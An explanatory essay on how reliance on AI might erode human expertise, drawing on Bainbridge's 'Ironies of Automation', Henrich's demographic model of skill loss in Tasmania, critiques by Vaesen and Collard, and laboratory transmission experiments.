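# Could reliance on AI leave too few people to keep a skill alive?

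## How a skill can disappear although nobody decides to drop it

Groups of people have lost skills in both old crafts and modern industries, usually without anyone choosing to. People stop doing a kind of work for sensible reasons, fewer newcomers take it up, and when the work is needed again, nobody can do it well. The subject has drawn new attention because AI systems now do part of the work of accountants, doctors, programmers and other experts, who may therefore do less of it themselves.

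How well AI can do such work in late 2026 depends on the task. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a test for the AI-data company Mercor in which 12 junior accountants averaged about 37% on simplified, well-defined problems, while the newest models scored at or near 100%. A month later, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported that the best model scored only 12% on its far harder benchmark, which covers law, finance, chip design and other fields.

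A practitioner here means a person who can do the work without AI and does it often enough to stay able. Unaided skill is how well a person performs without AI, which can differ widely from the quality of the work they produce with it.

### Why written instructions are not enough

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on automated industrial plants, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) drew on studies of operators who had to bring a process to a new level. Experienced operators made few adjustments, and the output moved smoothly to the target. With inexperienced operators, it swung back and forth around the target. A manual can state the target, but it cannot easily teach how large a correction to make and when, which the experienced operators had learned by making corrections. Bainbridge thought that knowledge about the process also depends on practice, and that people who are taught it only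 in a classroom, without practical exercises, probably understand little of it and remember even less of it.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pass on by working together and never fully write down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) found that it is important even in bomb design, a field rich in equations. Drawing on the historical record and designers' recollections, they concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense be "uninvented", and building them again would partly resemble inventing them. The loss would not be complete, because the physics would still be in print and everyone would know that such weapons can work.

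A hard skill depends on practice and teaching. The people who have it must keep practising, because it fades without use. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports on skills that involve movement, estimated that people who stopped practising lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the gain in speed after about thirteen. A lawyer's or a radiologist's judgement may fade at a very different rate. People with the skill must also teach it, because even those who never stop practising eventually retire.

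Teaching matters even more for skills that belong to cumulative culture, meaning skills built up over generations that no one person could have invented alone. A clever person can reinvent a simple trick, but a group that loses a skill as complex as modern surgery cannot count on talent to bring it back.

### Three routes to loss

Deskilling is the decline of a person's skill through lack of practice. The word can also describe a job that comes to demand less skill, and *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) gives both senses. A job can change in this way while the person who holds it stays as able as before, at least for a time. Bainbridge gives the example of an operator who ran a plant by hand for years and then spent years watching a computer run it. Despite all those years in the job, the operator may have become inexperienced at the controls again, and so has to wait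 and see what each adjustment does and cannot easily tell a fault in the plant from a clumsy correction.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that each act of handing a task to AI may be reasonable, even efficient, but that together these acts wear away the skill. How much this already happens to people who use AI is less certain. The best-known field evidence comes from doctors and pilots, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls it still sparse and contested.

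Never-skilling happens when newcomers fail to acquire a skill because AI does the work they would have learned it from. In medicine, for example, trainees learn to diagnose by taking on harder and harder cases under supervision. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) warns that if AI consistently supplies the answer, trainees may finish the same number of cases without having to decide the difficult ones. The effort itself seems to help people learn. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, cites research in which conditions that made a skill harder to acquire also made it last longer and carry over better to new problems.

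A tool can therefore help one generation and harm the next. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* quotes Matt Beane, a researcher on work and technology, who says that senior software engineers often work faster and better with AI, while younger ones lose the collaboration with experts from which they would have learned. Four decades earlier, Bainbridge described a similar situation in control rooms. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated systems of the time, and there was some concern that those systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. Never-skilling is hard to see because a profession can look healthy until its older members leave.

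The remedies differ too. According to *AI as Teammate*, deskilling has a straightforward remedy in principle, which is to bring back the practice that AI displaced. A person who never had the skill needs a teacher as well as practice, and teachers are scarce once the last good practitioners have retired.

A skill can also decline because the group that has it has become too small or too scattered to reproduce its best performance, even if everyone in the group practises daily and would gladly teach. Most learners of a hard skill end up somewhat worse than the expert they learned from, and a few end up better. A large group is likely to have some of these better learners in every generation, and the next generation can learn from them, but a small group may have none, which leaves it with a best teacher a little worse than the last one. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*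 (2026) recounts that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich built a mathematical model of this kind of learning in 2004. Scattering a group has the same effect as shrinking it. If a hundred violin makers visit each other's workshops, they can all learn from the best of the hundred, but if they are spread evenly across twenty towns without contact, each can learn only from the best of five.

According to NSEAD, a society for teachers of art and design, the most endangered British crafts have very few practitioners, few or no trainees, and no workable way to train more. The makers often serve tiny markets and can't take time away from their work to teach, because they fear the market will vanish in the meantime. When so few people practise a craft, a change at one firm can end it nationwide. According to the Contemporary Glass Society's *Stained glass* (2023), mouth-blown flat glass, which is used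 in stained-glass windows, became extinct as a craft in the UK after English Antique Glass stopped making it when the firm moved in 2022.

These routes also reinforce one another. Experts who are out of practice teach less well, so fewer newcomers learn to do the work, which leaves everyone in the field with fewer able colleagues to learn from. AI could start this process by taking over experts' daily work, taking over juniors' work, or letting an employer run the same department with a third of the staff. It might do so even without job losses, if people ask a machine the questions they used to ask each other.

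### Headcount, effective population and unaided skill

The number of people in a profession is easy to count but can be nearly useless as a sign of how well the skill is surviving. Suppose that 1,000 people hold a licence in some medical specialty, spread evenly over 20 hospitals that never exchange trainees or compare methods. The effective population, meaning the number of learners who are in contact and can learn from the same experts, is only 50 in each hospital. Suppose also that AI has done most of the diagnosis for years, and that only one specialist in five can still do it well alone. A newcomer who wants to learn the work without AI then has ten people in the hospital to learn from, even though all 1,000 specialists still have their jobs and licences.

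Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, show with a worked example how far headcount can mislead. They compare a population of 1,000 with one of 500. Ten generations ago the larger population fell to 10 people before it recovered, while the smaller one has always numbered 500. The measure they borrow from genetics is the size of an idealised population, in which everyone has an equal chance of passing something on, that would undergo the same amount of random change. By that measure the population of 1,000 has an effective size of about 92. If one learner in ten comes up with a new variant of a practice, they expect about 41 variants in the larger population and 223 in the smaller. (They add that culture may recover from such a collapse much faster than genes do.)

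For a population of constant size N, their formula is

N_e = (N − 1) / σ²

where N_e is the effective size and σ² is the variance in how many learners take the practice from each person. If 1,000 learners pick their teachers at random from 1,000 people, σ² is about 1 and N_e is close to 1,000. If all of them learn from the same ten teachers, σ² rises to about 100 and N_e drops to about 10, with no change in the headcount.

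Deffner and colleagues object to the common practice of equating effective size with the number of people who share information, since it also matters who learns from whom. The objection is fair, but their measure bears on how many variants of a practice survive and is a poor guide to how good the best practitioner is. Ten superb teachers may be just what a skill needs to stay at a high level, but they leave fewer alternatives if their shared method stops working.

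When researchers rate crafts for the UK's Red List of Endangered Crafts, they consider the makers' average age and the opportunities to learn as well as the number of makers and trainees, according to Benchpeg's *Craft skills remain under threat with 20 new additions*. To assess professions that work with AI, they would also need to know how many people can still do the work without it.

Ordinary results will not supply that figure. Greengrass argues that performance with assistance does not reliably show what a person has learned, and cites emerging evidence that it can hide weaker performance once the assistance is gone. Sources appear to disagree about how visible the decline is. *AI as Teammate* calls deskilling the most visible of the harms, because people do worse on assessments they used to pass. Jacob Sherson, who directs a centre for research on human and machine intelligence at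 Aarhus University, told Communications of the ACM that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight". Sherson is probably right where nobody tests people without AI and compares the results with earlier ones, but the decline is visible where someone does.

### When a loss matters

Most lost skills are no cause for regret. In the 1950s, engineers measured their prowess by how many digits they could read off a slide rule. On February 1, 1972, Hewlett-Packard introduced the HP-35, a pocket calculator that could work out logarithms and trigonometric functions with one keystroke. It made the slide rule obsolete seemingly overnight, according to the University of Minnesota's *Slip sliding away*. Computational Complexity's *The Calculator Transition* (2026) describes how its author, in high school at the end of the 1970s, took a slide rule into a chemistry exam for fun, got numbers that were well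 off and ran out of time. The author now calls the slide rule a lost art and observes that civilization survived.

The exam also shows why losing the skill of using a slide rule did so little harm. The teacher gave credit for the wrong numbers because the formulas were right. The teacher and the student both still knew the chemistry, so they could tell whether an answer was sensible, and anyone who doubted a calculator could try another. Nobody needed a slide rule to check, repair or build a calculator.

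The loss of a skill matters when people still need the skill to judge, repair or replace whatever took over from it. Operators of Bainbridge's automated plants still needed their skills, because the designers expected them to notice when the automatic control went wrong and then to take over. A takeover usually comes when something unusual is happening, so the operator needs more skill than for normal running, after a long spell with no chance to practise. But Bainbridge also described plants that, unlike an aircraft in flight, can be shut down simply and cheaply. The problem hardly arises there, because the system can shut itself down and nobody needs to run it by hand.

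Much of the argument about AI depends on which of these cases it resembles. People who are not worried like to compare it to the calculator, and the comparison has some force. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the fear in the 1960s that calculators would ruin pupils' grasp of mathematics. It concludes that the fear proved unfounded, because schools protected the core skills and shifted their emphasis to higher-order reasoning. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that the comparison holds for AI, which is now moving into judgement and interpretation, the kind of higher-order work that schools shifted towards.

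In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark from a company that sells AI training data, a client who has moved out of her condo asks whether to complete its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would satisfy the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting that requirement around the end of August 2027, which she would want to know in case the sale ran late. She could lose the tax break even if every statement in the answer were true. To notice the omission, a reviewer has to know what a good tax adviser would have raised, and that knowledge is a large part of a tax adviser's skill.

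How much loss of skill a society should accept is partly a matter of values. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) grants that people might reasonably give up driving in return for safety and convenience, but not science, because someone must have the tacit knowledge to evaluate a surprising result from an AI system. This distinction is less firm than it looks. Giving up driving is safe only if the car never needs a person to take over, and some scientific skills may turn out to be as dispensable as using a slide rule. Each skill has to be judged separately, and the judgment can change as machines become more reliable or other ways of checking them appear.

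Any suspected loss raises four questions. The first is what shrank, which could be the number of practitioners, the intake of trainees, the contact between practitioners, or the amount of work they did themselves. The second is what people could no longer do, as opposed to what they did less often. The third is who noticed, and whether they noticed through a test or a failure. The fourth is what recovery took, which varies widely. Sieve and riddle making (a riddle is a coarse sieve) was extinct in the UK in 2017, and NSEAD reports that two new makers have since revived it. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected that recovering the skill of making nuclear weapons would be closer to inventing them again.

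## Tasmania: a model of how a smaller population loses its hardest skills

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) built his model to explain why the people of Tasmania, the large island south of the Australian mainland, apparently had fewer kinds of tools than their ancestors. The first inhabitants walked there at least 34,000 years ago, over land that the rising sea flooded between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, as the last ice age ended. The flooding eventually left a strait 200 kilometres wide. When Europeans arrived some ten thousand years later, the islanders also had far fewer kinds of tools than people on the mainland. Henrich argued that isolation could have caused the loss by leaving each generation with too few people to learn from.

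Aboriginal Tasmanians, or palawa, are a living people, and their name for the island is lutruwita. The losses Henrich describes, if they happened at all, happened thousands of years before the British settled the island in 1803. They have nothing to do with the population collapse that followed settlement. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart (2024), in *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)*, attribute that collapse to violence, lost hunting grounds, introduced disease and falling birth rates. Some scholars later treated the islanders as extinct. According to AustLit, a database of Australian writing, the historian Rebe Taylor has shown that two of them, Ernest Westlake and Rhys Jones, overlooked signs in their own findings that Aboriginal Tasmanians had survived. Cameron, a Tasmanian Aboriginal author related to the Pairrebeene/Trawlwoolway clan, has worked for decades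 to bring her ancestors' voices into accounts of their history.

Jones, the archaeologist who first proposed that the islanders' culture had declined, wrote of a "slow strangulation of the mind". Henrich rejects the idea of mental decline. His model assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, and it shows how skills can be lost even if everyone is as clever and hard-working as before.

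### What archaeologists found

Bone tools provide the clearest evidence of decline. People in Tasmania were making them at least 18,000 years ago. At the Rocky Cape site, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from three to one 7,000 years ago to fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago, and the Europeans who later recorded the islanders' possessions never mentioned one.

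Tasmanians may also have lost the skill of making warm clothing. Wear marks on ancient bone tools suggest that people used some of them to make cold-weather clothes. The Tasmanians described by Europeans slung wallaby skins over their shoulders and spread grease or ochre on their bare skin, while people in southern Australia wrapped themselves in possum-skin cloaks.

Fish also disappeared from the record. Between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, they seem to have supplied about a fifth of the islanders' meat. Fish bones then became rarer, and by 3,800 years ago they were gone from sites all over the island, although the rest of the diet changed little. Europeans who caught large numbers of fish there reported that the islanders were surprised by the catch and disgusted when offered a share. Henrich thinks the disgust came after the loss, since people who have never seen anyone eat a cold, slimy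 creature tend to find the idea revolting.

Henrich estimates that the entire Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items when Europeans arrived. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. Tasmanians had no fishhooks, nets, barbed spears, spear-throwers or boomerangs, though people on the Australian mainland used all of these.

Yet some skills improved. Stone tools became smaller and finer, and their makers used stone from more distant sources. Tasmanian women dived for crustaceans, a risky technique that Henrich had not come across among other foragers in cold climates. A good explanation therefore has to show how the same people could lose some skills while improving others.

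### A school of archery

*Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (Henrich, 2006) illustrates the model with an imaginary archery school. A grandmaster who scores 150 trains 1,000 novices. Most could not hit the target before training, and most now score between 20 and 40, so the typical graduate scores about 120 points below the master. This shortfall is the transmission loss, α. Graduates' scores also vary, and Henrich sets this spread, β, at 20 points. The best graduate then becomes the new grandmaster and trains the next class.

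Henrich asks what would happen if each class had ten novices instead of 1,000. By his formula, a novice in either school has about one chance in 400 of outshooting the master. A class of 1,000 will on average contain two or three such people, and its best graduate will score about 180, so the next class gets a better teacher. With ten novices, only about one class in forty will contain such a person. The best graduate of a class of ten will score about 88 on average, and the best of that graduate's ten pupils about 25, which is less than a typical member of the first class scored. The small school's skill declines even though its novices are as talented as the large school's and start with the same master.

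### The formula

In the model, every learner in a new generation finds the most skilled person in the previous one and tries to copy that person. The learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Statisticians use it to describe the highest values in repeated samples, which suits a model in which the best person is picked again and again. (Henrich checked that another common curve, the logistic, leads to similar conclusions.)

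The average skill changes from one generation to the next for two reasons:

- Learners copy the best person and not an average one. In a group of N people, the best stands above the average by β × ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, so the gap widens as the group grows.
- Learners fall short of the person they copy. The most common result is α below that person. The average result is a little better, at α − 0.577β below, because a few very good learners pull it up. The number 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes with the Gumbel curve.

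Subtracting the shortfall from the gain gives Henrich's main result:

Δz = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here z measures skill, Δz is the change in average skill from one generation to the next, and N is the effective population of learners. The group is getting worse when Δz is negative.

The spread β helps because it occasionally produces a learner who is better than the teacher and worth copying. Much of the spread comes from mistakes, misunderstandings and risky experiments, and it makes most learners no better off. But if everyone in the group made the same mistakes, no learner would ever do better than the teacher.

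Because the formula contains the logarithm of N, proportional changes in group size matter more than absolute ones. Halving the group reduces the skill gained per generation by 0.69β, whether the group shrinks from 4,000 to 2,000 or from 100 to 50. Adding 100 learners to a group of 100 therefore helps as much as adding 2,000 to a group of 2,000.

Setting Δz to zero gives the critical population size, N*, at which average skill neither rises nor falls:

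N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

The notation exp(x) means 2.718 to the power of x. The critical population size depends only on the ratio of α to β, which is high if learners usually fall far short of the expert and their results vary little. Each increase of one in the ratio multiplies the critical population size by about 2.7, so a skill that is only moderately harder to pass on can need a much larger group. The following table shows this effect for three skills and what happens to each when the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000.

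| Ratio α/β | Critical population size N* | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 83 | +3.87β | +2.48β |
| 7.5 | about 1,015 | +1.37β | −0.02β |
| 8.5 | about 2,760 | +0.37β | −1.02β |

Improvement per generation falls by the same amount, about 1.39β, for all three skills. The easiest skill keeps improving, but more slowly, the middle one almost stops improving, and the hardest, which had been improving slowly, now declines. Henrich uses this to explain why the Tasmanians' stone tools got better while their bone tools disappeared.

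Henrich illustrated the same fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 with a ratio of 7 for the easier skill and 9 for the harder one. He described the harder skill as improving slowly before the fall, but at a ratio of 9 the critical size is about 4,550, so 4,000 learners would already be losing the skill. A ratio of 8.5 fits his description better and doesn't change the argument.

### What happens below the critical size

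When a group falls below the critical size, N*, it loses the skill gradually. Its best practitioners are as good as before and can still teach, but each new generation will on average be slightly worse than the last. Some generations may still improve. Even at exactly N*, only about 43% of generations contain anyone who surpasses the previous best, but those gains are large enough to offset the losses in the other generations.

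If α and β never changed, the decline would go on forever. In *Model 9*, an online tutorial that rebuilds the model as a computer simulation, Mesoudi calls this unrealistic, since nobody can have less than no skill. He suggests letting α depend on the level of skill, because an elaborate craft is harder to copy than a crude one. Learners then lose less as the craft gets simpler, and the decline can stop at a level the smaller group can sustain. By Henrich's formula, 4,000 learners can sustain skills with a ratio of α to β of up to about 8.9, and 1,000 learners up to about 7.5. A group might therefore keep making nets, but coarser ones. If a cruder version is useless, people may stop making the thing altogether.

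If enough learners return, average skill starts to rise again from whatever level it has fallen to, provided that someone is left for them to copy. The critical size is therefore also not a tipping point, beyond which a decline would feed itself and continue after its cause has gone. But recovery can be much slower than the loss. For the hardest skill in the table, it would take about 27 generations with 4,000 learners to regain what ten generations with 1,000 learners would lose.

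A society also has no single critical size, because each skill has its own. A group of 1,000 is twelve times the size needed for the easiest skill in the table, but less than half the size needed for the hardest.

Many people learn a craft mainly from a parent and never meet the best practitioner. Henrich added this to the model by letting a share p of the learning come from the best practitioner and the rest from parents:

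Δz = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Changes in either direction become slower, but the critical size stays the same as long as p is above zero. If 20% of the learning comes from the best practitioner, a decline takes five times as long.

Henrich's model assumes that learners can find the best person in the whole population. He admits that this is unrealistic, but argues that it works against his conclusion. If people can reach only the best person nearby, the effective population is smaller than the model supposes, and losses become more likely. Critics have not accepted this defence, and Vaesen (2016) denies that the model shows that population size is decisive.

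### How well the model fits Tasmania

Henrich started from Jones's estimate that 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. He left out children and allowed for men and women doing different work, which gave him about 1,000 learners for a given skill, or 800 if older people no longer took up new practices. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart report that population estimates have ranged from 800 to 20,000 and conclude that the higher ones are more likely.

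The economic historian Noel Butlin put Tasmania's population at 9,000. With Henrich's allowances, that would give 2,250 learners, who could sustain skills with a ratio of up to about 8.3 instead of 7.5. Most skills would fare the same either way, but a skill with a ratio of 8 would decline with Jones's figure and improve with Butlin's. Nobody knows the ratio for making bone tools. Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would one day estimate α and β for real crafts. Without such estimates, the model can show how the loss could have happened, but not that the population was too small to prevent it.

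A head count from around 1800 is a poor guide to conditions 10,000 years earlier. Henrich's argument depends more on the loss of contact. He supposes that before the flood, people in Tasmania belonged to a network that reached into southern Australia, so their effective population was much larger than the number who lived nearby. The argument also requires that the islanders stayed in touch with one another, and there is some evidence that they did. Tools made of fine stone from one quarry turned up widely along the western and northern coasts, and when Europeans brought dogs, hunting with them spread quickly across the island.

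The speed of the loss is harder to explain. With 1,000 learners and a ratio of 8.5, the best practitioner would be no better than a typical learner at the start after eight or nine generations, perhaps two centuries, but the bone tools took several thousand years to disappear. The model can fit this slower loss if the population was only slightly too small, if the tools became easier to copy as they became simpler, or if the number of learners fell slowly. A slow fall is plausible because the sea kept rising for six or seven thousand years after it first cut Tasmania off, shrinking the island from about 115,000 square kilometres to about 68,000. But because the model can fit both a quick loss and a very slow one, the timing provides little evidence for it.

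The model does better at explaining why the lost tools never came back. In thousands of years, some islander may well have reinvented a fishing spear. But the next generation would have had to copy it with the same transmission loss and the same number of learners as before, so the skill would probably have faded again, leaving nothing for archaeologists to find. Henrich contrasts this with cultural drift, in which a small group loses a practice by accident, such as when the few people who know it happen to have no pupils. Drift would affect simple tools as well as complex ones, and nothing would stop a useful tool from spreading again once someone had reinvented it. If drift were the cause, the record should show tools disappearing and reappearing, but in Tasmania the complex ones disappeared and did not return.

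### Was anything of value lost?

The anthropologist Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, rejected the whole account. He thought the Tasmanians' tools were sufficient for their needs. Learning to make and use a better tool takes time, and people may sensibly settle for a simpler one if the improvement is too small to justify the practice. He thought skills disappear more often because people change how they get food or which technology they use than because they have too few experts to imitate. If he is right, losing the bone tools did little harm, as with the slide rule.

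Other researchers had proposed similar explanations for particular losses. Vanderwal suggested that grease and ochre may have protected people from the weather better than clothing did. Allen argued that giving up fish made sense on an island with plenty of seals and mutton birds, which are seabirds rich in fat.

Henrich replied that if a cold, wet coast made such tools and foods not worth the trouble, people on similar coasts should have given them up too. He compared Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which is about ten degrees farther from the equator and has much the same wind and vegetation. The Yahgan and Ona who lived there also hunted seals and birds and gathered shellfish. They used grease and ochre against the cold, but they also wore sewn capes, leggings and moccasins. They fished with lines, nets and barbed spears, and the Yahgan travelled in sewn bark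 canoes. Making a bone-tipped arrow took a Fuegian craftsman 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials.

The population of Tierra del Fuego was at least twice that of Tasmania, and its people had contact with larger groups to the north. Their baskets, cradles and clothing closely resembled those along the Chilean coast. But they were still somewhat isolated and lacked some things their northern neighbours had, such as pottery and fishhooks. The model would predict this order, with the least contact and the simplest tools in Tasmania. The comparison is good evidence against the idea that climate alone made the tools useless. It is weaker evidence for the model, since two places on different continents differ in many ways besides the number of people to learn from.

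In his reply to Read, Henrich also questioned how people could have made the calculation Read described. A Tasmanian who had never seen a boomerang could not know how long it would take to learn to throw one. If people had tried making bone tools and decided they were not worth the effort, later sites should contain many unfinished or clumsy ones, but they do not. These points make it less likely that each learner chose deliberately, but a craft can also fade without anyone judging whether it is worth the effort. If people needed fewer bone tools for some other reason, each generation would have seen fewer in use and learned to make fewer.

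Both men also cited counts of tool parts that the anthropologist Wendell Oswalt had compiled for foraging peoples around the world. Henrich added up the parts of the most complex tool in each of four categories, because he expected a small population to lose its most complex tools first. The total was 7 for Tasmania and 23 for the Yahgan. Climate explained about half of the variation between peoples, and a people in Tasmania's climate would be expected to total about 27. The Tiwi, who live on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland, scored 6 where their climate predicted about 15. The people of Groote Eylandt, an island that has the same climate score but had regular contact with the mainland, scored close to their predicted level.

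The Andaman Islanders, in the Indian Ocean, fit the model less well. They also lived on islands, but their tools were more complex than their climate predicted. Henrich suggested that they might have had contact with mainland Asia, and pointed to mentions of them in old Chinese, Japanese and Arab writings, but he conceded that this was "not much to go on". If a researcher infers how much contact a people had after seeing how complex their tools were, almost any result will agree with the model.

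### How firm is the evidence of a decline?

The most quoted contrast, between about 24 Tasmanian tools and hundreds more on the mainland, is the least reliable part of the case. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology*, found that the publications Henrich cited for it did not support it. Henrich told them that he had taken the figures from Jones, who had compared the Tasmanian tools with a "guesstimate" of a combined total for the mainland. This exaggerates the difference, because a total for many peoples will be larger than the toolkit of any one of them. Collard and colleagues conclude that the Tasmanian toolkit was not dramatically simpler than those of other Aboriginal peoples. Oswalt avoided this problem by comparing one people with another, and his counts still put Tasmania at or near the bottom.

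The evidence that Tasmanians gave up fishing is also disputed. Everett Bassett has argued that they may never have fished, and that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of seals that people butchered there. Henrich answered that seal bones continue through the later layers while fish bones do not. The fish bones also come from as many as 30 species, which suggests that people used traps. He added that his argument does not depend on fishing, because it would be just as puzzling if islanders on a rich coast had never learned to fish. That is a fair defence, since the model can explain why a small group fails to develop a skill as well as why it loses one, but if Bassett is right, the model still loses one of its most striking examples of a lost skill.

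Jones's claim that the islanders had forgotten how to make fire rests on much less evidence. In *The polemics of making fire in Tasmania*, Taylor points out that Jones had archaeological evidence for his claim about fish but none for his claim about fire, and that it is hard to imagine what such evidence could be. Henrich mentions the fire claim only in a note, where he says that at least some groups on the island could probably make fire when Europeans came. Written testimony may help with such questions. *The polemics of eating fish in Tasmania* describes a little-used collection of Westlake's notes from 1908 to 1910, which record interviews with 95 Tasmanians, both Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal, about traditional life.

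That leaves the bone tools as the best evidence that people in Tasmania once had a skill and later did not. Even the case for warm clothing depends partly on wear marks found on some of these tools. The decline in bone tools is well documented, but archaeologists can see only that people stopped making them, not whether anyone still knew how or wished that someone did.

Henrich found a few cases elsewhere where the loss seems harder to explain as a choice. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described the Torres Islands, a remote group in northern Vanuatu. The islanders' ancestors must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but by the early twentieth century the islanders had only bamboo rafts, which were useless for fishing and too flimsy to take beyond the nearby islands. They still had wood, and it is difficult to believe that they had no use for a good canoe. People on the neighbouring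 Banks Islands also lost the skill and went without canoes for a time. By the middle of the nineteenth century those on the largest island were building canoes again, but these were cruder than the old ones and could not carry people beyond the local islands.

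## Tests of the model: experiments, surveys and the kayaks of north-west Greenland

In Henrich's model, a skill depends on how many people can learn from its best practitioner. Many archaeologists adopted the idea, and some used it to explain why people in northern Europe gave up the bow and arrow near the end of the last ice age. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues objected in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that the model misdescribes how people learn and fits the evidence badly. Both objections are relevant to modern professions, where newcomers also learn from particular people rather than from the profession as a whole.

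### Whom people copy

In the model, large groups do better only because everyone copies the best person. If children copied only their parents, an exceptional person would teach only his or her own children, and group size would not affect average skill. Group size would also have no effect if everyone copied the most common method, since the best method is usually rare. Vaesen found this second result in the simulations of *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), in which copying people at random linked skill to population size only within a certain range. Vaesen and colleagues later simulated children copying their parents, and cited studies of small-scale societies in which people seemed to learn mostly from their parents.

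In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that children learn the basics from their parents and later copy someone else if that person is clearly better. The Aka, foragers in central Africa, told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent, but Aka boys and young men also learned hunting from great elephant hunters. People's own reports can also mislead. Robert Aunger found that the food taboos of adults in the Congo Basin no longer matched those of their parents, although people there tended to name a parent as their teacher.

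This evidence makes it unlikely that people anywhere copy only their parents. It is weaker evidence that learners pick the best teacher, and Henrich and colleagues concede that some of the studies do not show why learners turned to people outside the family.

They also pointed out that Henrich had already added learning from parents to the model without changing the critical population size. But his formula assumes that children who copy their parents lose no skill, on average. If they lose as much as other learners do, and half of all learning comes from parents, a skill with a ratio of α to β of 5 needs about 7,000 learners instead of 83. Less selective learning therefore makes losses more likely, as Henrich had argued, but it also makes the critical size very hard to estimate.

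Modern professional training looks most like the two-stage pattern. A hospital or firm assigns a junior's first teachers, who are rarely the best in the field, and guidelines and examinations pass on the most common practice. Later, people who want to improve seek out someone known to be good, perhaps through a fellowship at a leading hospital. The size of the profession matters mainly at this later stage, and only if learners can tell who is good. If everyone works with AI, learners may see only who gets good results with it, which is a poor guide to who could teach the unaided skill.

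### Practice, and what counts as a hard skill

Vaesen and colleagues also objected that the model ignores practice. A group that has lost its most gifted members can make up for the loss by practising more. It may also accept a lower standard. In their example, a group catches 100 fish a day with nets until a disease kills some of its members, and the less skilled survivors catch 90. The survivors might keep using nets rather than switch to a simpler method, because they have fewer people to feed or can trade for other food.

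Henrich and colleagues answered that many tools fail completely when one part is missing. If people forget how to make bowstrings, their bows become useless rather than slightly worse. Either outcome is possible, depending on the skill. The point about practice is a serious objection to the model, but it is little reassurance where AI takes over the work, because the remaining practitioners would practise less.

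The two sides also disagreed about which skills are hard. Vaesen and colleagues argued that making a bone point in Tasmania took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The islanders stopped making these points but kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which look much harder to learn. The model predicts that the hardest skills are lost first. Henrich and colleagues deferred Tasmania to a separate paper, but remarked on the importance of considering everything a tool was used with. A simple point could have been part of a demanding craft such as sewing warm clothes. That is possible, but it means that nobody can test the prediction from the points alone.

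A different definition of complexity can also weaken the effect of population. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) treated a technology as complex if changing one part strongly affects how the others work. Population then mattered much less. Henrich and colleagues noted that population still mattered in that model when learners copied the best person, so this dispute also depends on whom people copy.

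### Experiments with more and fewer teachers

In a laboratory, researchers can control how many people each learner may watch. *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments with chains of ten "generations" of volunteers, each of which learned from the one before. In the first experiment, beginners learned to use an image-editing program. Their skill improved over the generations when each learner could learn from five people in the previous generation, but not when each could learn from only one. The second experiment tested loss more directly, because it started with people trained to tie difficult knots. The skill declined faster when learners had one person to learn from than when they had five.

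In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues used a computer game to test whether small groups would abandon a difficult tool. Players in groups of two, four, eight or 16 saw how to make a simple arrowhead, which earned little, and a complex fishing net, which earned more but was easier to get wrong. They could see the others' scores before choosing whom to copy. According to Henrich and colleagues, small groups were much more likely to fall back on the simple tool and permanently lose the ability to use the complex one. This resembles what Henrich proposed for Tasmania, though a short game among strangers leaves out most of what keeps a craft going, such as years of practice and a reason to care about the result.

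Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found the opposite with paper planes. They recruited 543 students and ran chains of eight generations. Each learner saw one, two or four planes from the previous generation and how far each had flown, then built one. Every learner had the same average time to study each plane. In the chains with one plane to copy, the last generation's planes flew 1.21 metres farther than the first's. With two planes the gain was 0.22 metres, and with four the distance fell by 0.23 metres, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero.

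Learners in the larger groups did have better planes to copy, since the best of four first planes usually flies farther than a single one. Like learners in the small groups, they tended to copy the planes that flew well. But the more planes they saw, the less their own planes resembled the earlier ones. Fay and colleagues suggest that these learners had too much to remember, because people can hold only about four pieces of information in mind at once, and each plane came with at least three: its shape, how to fold it and how far it flew. In terms of Henrich's model, the larger groups seem to have had a higher transmission loss, α, which the model assumes is the same for groups of any size.

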